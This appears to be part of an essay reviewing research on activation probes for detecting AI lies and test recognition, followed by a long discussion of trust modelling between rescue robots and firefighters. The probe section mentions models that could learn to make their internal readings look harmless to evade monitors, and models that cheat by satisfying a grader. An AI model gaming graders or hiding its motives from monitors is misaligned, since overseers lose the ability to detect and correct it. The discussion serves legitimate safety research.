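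Current readings of a model's activations often don't track the same property in every case. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes meant to detect lies from activations. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It could give "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. Probes that had learned to detect disobedience instead of falsehood flagged the true answer as a lie and passed the false one. All eight probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind, because they relied on something that had gone together with truth in their training examples. The researchers then built a new probe from more varied examples, and it passed all three tests.

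*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a similar failure that supports both sides. Probes trained only on cases in which a model followed honest instructions scored near zero when the model was deceptive. Guessing would score 0.5, so these probes ranked falsehoods above truths almost every time. Probes trained on a mixture of cases scored 1.000. The model's activations contained the information all along, but a researcher with only the narrower probe would have drawn exactly the wrong conclusion.

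The researcher's choice of prompt wording can even affect scores more than differences between models do. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a common method for measuring whether models recognise tests, which compares activations on test-like and ordinary prompts. Across four small models, changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between model size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. Less than 1 percent of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between the models. Averaging over many wordings helped, but adding more test questions hardly did. The findings show that this method can't rank the models, but not that models fail to recognise tests.

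Verbal readings of a model's activations also need checking. Anthropic warns that they sometimes describe phrases that never appeared in the conversation. An invented motive is harder to catch than an invented phrase because it can't be checked against the text. Developers could also make the readings unreliable by training on them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking readings would encourage it to satisfy whoever reads them. The activations would then be a signal instead of a sign, and the model's motive could again go undetected.

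For now, internal readings are best treated as cues, though unusually good ones. They can show what a model represents at a given moment, such as the possibility that it is being tested. A motive is a tendency that extends to situations that haven't happened yet, so a reading is evidence of a motive only if similar readings have predicted what models did when different motives led to different behaviour. A researcher could test this with Redwood's models by taking a reading from each cheating model and its original, then checking whether the readings rank them in the same order as their behaviour does when satisfying the grader conflicts with doing what the user wants.

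## Acting on the belief and telling the teammate

After watching the firefighter for an hour, the robot puts the chance that she can and will clear the stairwell at 0.7, and its own chance at 0.9. Knowing which teammate is more trustworthy isn't enough to decide who should do the work. That also depends on what else each of them could be doing, how bad a failure would be, and how much time and effort it would take to find out more first.

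### Who gets the job

Suppose freeing the victim is worth 10, and someone also has to search the floor above, a task worth 8. The robot has a heat camera and a 0.9 chance of completing the search in the smoke. The firefighter's chance is 0.2.

| Plan | Rubble | Search | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears, firefighter searches | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Firefighter clears, robot searches | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 14.2 |

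The robot is better at both jobs, yet the team gains more if the firefighter clears the rubble, because the robot's advantage is much larger in the search. If p is her chance of clearing it, she should get the job whenever

10p + 7.2 > 10.6,

that is, whenever p is above 0.34. If nobody had to search, the robot would compare 10p with 9, and she would need a p above 0.9.

In this example, a failed attempt only loses the reward. If her failure would also collapse the stairs, which the robot counts as −20, the condition becomes 10p − 20(1 − p) + 7.2 > 10.6.

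| Situation | Hand over the rubble if p is above | Who clears it when p is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No other job | 0.90 | Robot |
| A floor to search | 0.34 | Firefighter |
| A floor to search, and her failure would bring down the stairs | 0.78 | Robot |

Centeio Jorge points out in the thesis that it can be riskier not to trust someone than to trust them. In the second row, a robot that kept the rubble for itself would leave the team 3.6 points worse off.

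The robot could also check first, for example by watching her shift a similar beam at a safe distance from the stairs. Suppose this would show for certain whether she will succeed. If she will, the robot hands over the rubble and the team expects 17.2. If she won't, the robot keeps the job and the team expects 10.6. The average is 0.7 × 17.2 + 0.3 × 10.6, or about 15.2. If the stairs might fall, that is 4.6 better than the best decision without a check, but if they can't, it is only 1.0 better. If the delay loses the team 2 points, the robot should check only when the stairs might fall.

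When checking carries a penalty, the robot also needs two thresholds instead of one. With the stairs at risk and a 2-point penalty for the delay, it should clear the rubble itself if p is below about 0.30, hand the job to the teammate without checking if p is above about 0.91, and check if p is in between.

For their experiment on communicating trust, Centeio Jorge and colleagues built a virtual robot that uses a simpler rule. It relies on a person for a task when its trust in them exceeds the task's threshold and its confidence in that trust exceeds a second threshold. Confidence grows as observations agree with one another. The second threshold stops the robot from acting on weak evidence, but a fixed threshold would also make it wait in an emergency, when weak evidence may be enough.

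The robot also adds its scores for competence and willingness together, so a strong but reluctant firefighter can get the same total as a weak but eager one. According to the thesis, the eager one may be the better choice if the aim is to help her learn.

The payoffs depend on what the team wants. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, observe that different decisions may lead to the best performance, the lowest risk and the greatest satisfaction for the person. The 72 people in the thesis's simulated rescues ranked such aims. Forty-eight put achieving all the goals first, and 44 put their own willingness third. They thought willingness mattered more over a year of missions than in a single one.

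Among the 64 participants who were more willing to do some tasks than others, 56 percent preferred to work again with the robot that had planned around their willingness and 25 percent with the one that hadn't, but they trusted both robots about equally. A designer could reasonably let a person's preference decide between two plans of similar value, without expecting this to increase trust.

### Matching beliefs in both directions

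These calculations are only as good as the robot's estimate of the firefighter, and she needs an equally good estimate of the robot before she steps onto a floor it has called safe. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, apply the standard of appropriate trust in both directions. With a for the machine, h for the human and TWₕ(a) for the human's trustworthiness towards the machine, the two conditions are

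Bₐ(TWₕ(a)) = TWₕ(a) and Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) = TWₐ(h).

Their example is a car in which a person drives by following the machine's instructions and the machine takes over in danger. In the thesis's version, the machine warns the driver not to change lanes because another car is coming. To decide whether to take control, the machine has to predict whether the driver will obey, and a driver who considers its warnings unreliable may not. The machine therefore needs a belief about how trustworthy the driver believes it to be, written Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))).

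It also needs a correct belief about itself, Bₐ(TWₐ(h)) = TWₐ(h). The thesis relaxes these equalities to approximate ones, and has the machine act to reduce the gap

|Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))) − Bₐ(TWₐ(h))|,

which is the difference between how trustworthy it thinks the person finds it and how trustworthy it thinks it is. The 2021 paper's own test for overtrust and undertrust works less well, because it compares the machine's belief about itself with its belief about the person. An excellent machine and a mediocre driver would fail that test even if each judged the other perfectly.

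Reducing the gap can do harm if the machine is wrong about itself. Suppose the rescue robot's floor reports are right 60 percent of the time, and the firefighter knows this, but the robot believes the figure is 90 percent. The robot would find a gap of 30 points and try to replace her correct belief with its mistaken one by persuading her to trust it more. A machine can also close a gap by changing what it does. For example, if the driver values helping others, the car could stop at accidents and call the emergency services.

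*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes *trust satisficing*, an approach that accounts for changes in both how much people trust the robot and how much trust the situation requires. The robot would track trust through indirect measures, adapt its behaviour and leave value judgements to people. This suits a rescue, where the required trust changes from minute to minute, but the robot must still be reliable enough to justify the trust it tries to build. Suppose a firefighter should step onto a floor only if 95 percent sure that the robot's report is right. If its reports are right 90 percent of the time, the firefighter should stay off the floor.

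Nobody can confirm that Bₐ(TWₕ(a)) equals TWₕ(a), because there is no ground truth to compare it with, the same problem that made the supermarket cues hard to validate. Centeio Jorge and colleagues list other obstacles to using artificial trust in decisions, including the difficulty of designing one task that exercises every relevant property and the risk that participants will concentrate on the task and ignore the partnership. It is also unclear, according to the thesis, how a machine's certainty should affect its decisions. The stairwell example suggests part of an answer, since uncertainty matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences and checking takes little effort.

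### Telling people how far the machine trusts them

If the robot acts on its estimate, the firefighter will notice which jobs it keeps from her and may want to know why. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested ways for a robot to tell its human teammate. They had 120 people search a simulated disaster area for ten minutes with a virtual robot called RescueBot. The area held six victims, and participants needed the robot's help to rescue the critically injured ones. RescueBot kept scores for how much it trusted the participant to search rooms, remove obstacles and rescue victims.

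The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups, presumably of about 20 people each. One group saw only RescueBot's ordinary messages about its actions. The other five were also told how much it trusted them, each in a different style. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales. The table gives the averages that differed significantly from those of the first group.

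| What participants saw | Trust in the robot | Satisfaction | Robot's competence score for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Live bar chart, no explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.80 |
| Live written explanations | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live charts with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 | No significant difference |
| Occasional written summaries | 4.09 | 4.51 | No significant difference |
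| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four styles with explanations raised trust and satisfaction, while the bare chart did not. But the bare chart didn't differ significantly from the styles with explanations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanations caused the increases. A different student built each style, and the styles also differed in timing and layout. Most participants were young and had a background in computer science.

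Higher trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little before. The researchers did not measure how much trust RescueBot deserved, so the increase could have been a correction or the start of overtrust.

The share of joint work and participants' compliance with the robot's suggestions did not change significantly. The competence score rose in three groups, which may mean that people worked better once they knew the robot was assessing them. They may also have learned which actions raised its trust. In the group with live written explanations, RescueBot told people that its trust had risen because they had announced where they would search or asked for help with an obstacle. People could send more of these messages without searching any better. The message rate did not change significantly, which counts against this explanation, but groups of about 20 are too small to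 rule it out.

Participants behaved well and RescueBot's trust scores stayed high, so hardly any of them experienced the robot expressing distrust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues consider hiding distrust ethically problematic, but recognise that expressing it could damage the collaboration.

### When the judging changes the person

A robot's behaviour can also change the teammate's trustworthiness that it is trying to estimate. In the box-moving study, people took twice as long to answer a robot's calls after it began to fail. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* reports that participants' trust in the failing robot fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, while their trust in the robot that kept working hardly changed.

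Participants also rated how much confidence the robot could have in *them*. The average fell from 46 to 31 among those whose robot failed and rose from 48 to 59 among the others. This supports the behavioural result, which is weak by itself. After the failure, response times averaged 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 40, so a few very slow answers probably account for much of the increase.

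The researchers speculate that people became less trustworthy because they had lost trust in the robot. The two ratings correlated at 0.49 across all participants. But people had also come to like the robot less, and some may have found it more efficient to work alone. The study shows that a machine's failures can make people less responsive to it, but not which of these reasons explains the change.

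A robot that treats responsiveness as a fixed trait will blame its partner for reacting to the robot's mistakes. Suppose the firefighter promptly answered 19 of 20 calls before the robot dropped a beam near her, and 8 of 20 afterwards. The combined rate of 27 in 40 describes neither period. The robot should keep separate records for the two periods and first try to regain her trust, for instance by explaining what went wrong.

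Centeio Jorge expects that people who believe a robot distrusts them will also collaborate less. Neither experiment tested this directly, but if it is true, it is a problem for the formal account. Suppose the firefighter answers 90 percent of calls when the robot shows that it trusts her, and 40 percent when it shows that it doesn't. A robot that starts by trusting her will conclude that she is 90 percent reliable, and one that starts by distrusting her will conclude that she is 40 percent reliable. Both beliefs match her behaviour, so both count as appropriate, although the first team gets more than twice as many calls answered. The robot therefore has to consider how showing trust or distrust will affect her, as well as whether its belief is accurate.

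### Objections to rating human teammates

People have good reason to object when a machine rates their trustworthiness. Centeio Jorge acknowledges the fear that someone could lose a job or a loan because of a poor rating. Some researchers prefer to say that a machine has "expectations" of people rather than trust in them. That may be more accurate, but a firefighter could still lose a promotion because of the record, whatever it is called.

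The first objection concerns privacy. A log of the firefighter's reply times could reveal that she is exhausted or ill, and her employer might use it for purposes unrelated to the rescue. The thesis warns that someone could take a rating out of context and class a person as generally untrustworthy. A fire service could limit this risk by keeping separate ratings for each task and deleting them after the mission. The robot's estimates would then be less accurate, because it would start each mission with no earlier data about her.

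Ratings can also rest on unfair inferences. If a participant reported a critically injured victim who wasn't there, RescueBot told her that she had lied and lowered its scores for her competence and willingness by 0.4 each, though she may only have pressed the wrong button. The thesis notes that people with disabilities, unusual ways of communicating or a different cultural background are especially at risk when a machine infers willingness from behaviour. It recommends criteria suited to the situation, monitoring for bias and human oversight. These help only if the overseer can find out why a cue was misleading, which would be hard if, for example, a firefighter was hard of hearing and the log recorded only slow replies.

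A firefighter with a low rating may never get the chance to disprove it, like a passenger whom taxi drivers never pick up, and she also misses the practice. Centeio Jorge suggests that machines should sometimes explore instead of always acting on what they already believe. Exploring during a real fire could get someone killed, so the machine should give her the harder job during a drill.

People who know how they are rated may also change their behaviour to raise the rating. An explanation that lets the firefighter challenge her rating also lets her work out how to raise it. The best protection is to rate results the team needs. The team benefits if she raises her score by clearing passages faster and more safely, but if the score is based on quick replies, she can raise it by interrupting her work to answer the robot.

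Finally, a machine that hands out the work can leave it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The thesis's answer is to let people see and change the machine's decisions, and to reserve some decisions for people. Such control takes effort, and Centeio Jorge expects that rules on transparency and accountability, such as the European Union's AI Act, could require users to supply even more information. But control doesn't have to slow a team down. In the simulated rescues, participants who could change the robot's plan in advance finished about 19 seconds sooner than those who couldn't. They had time to study the plan before they started, but someone already lifting a beam doesn't, and needs a way to correct the robot with a single word or button.
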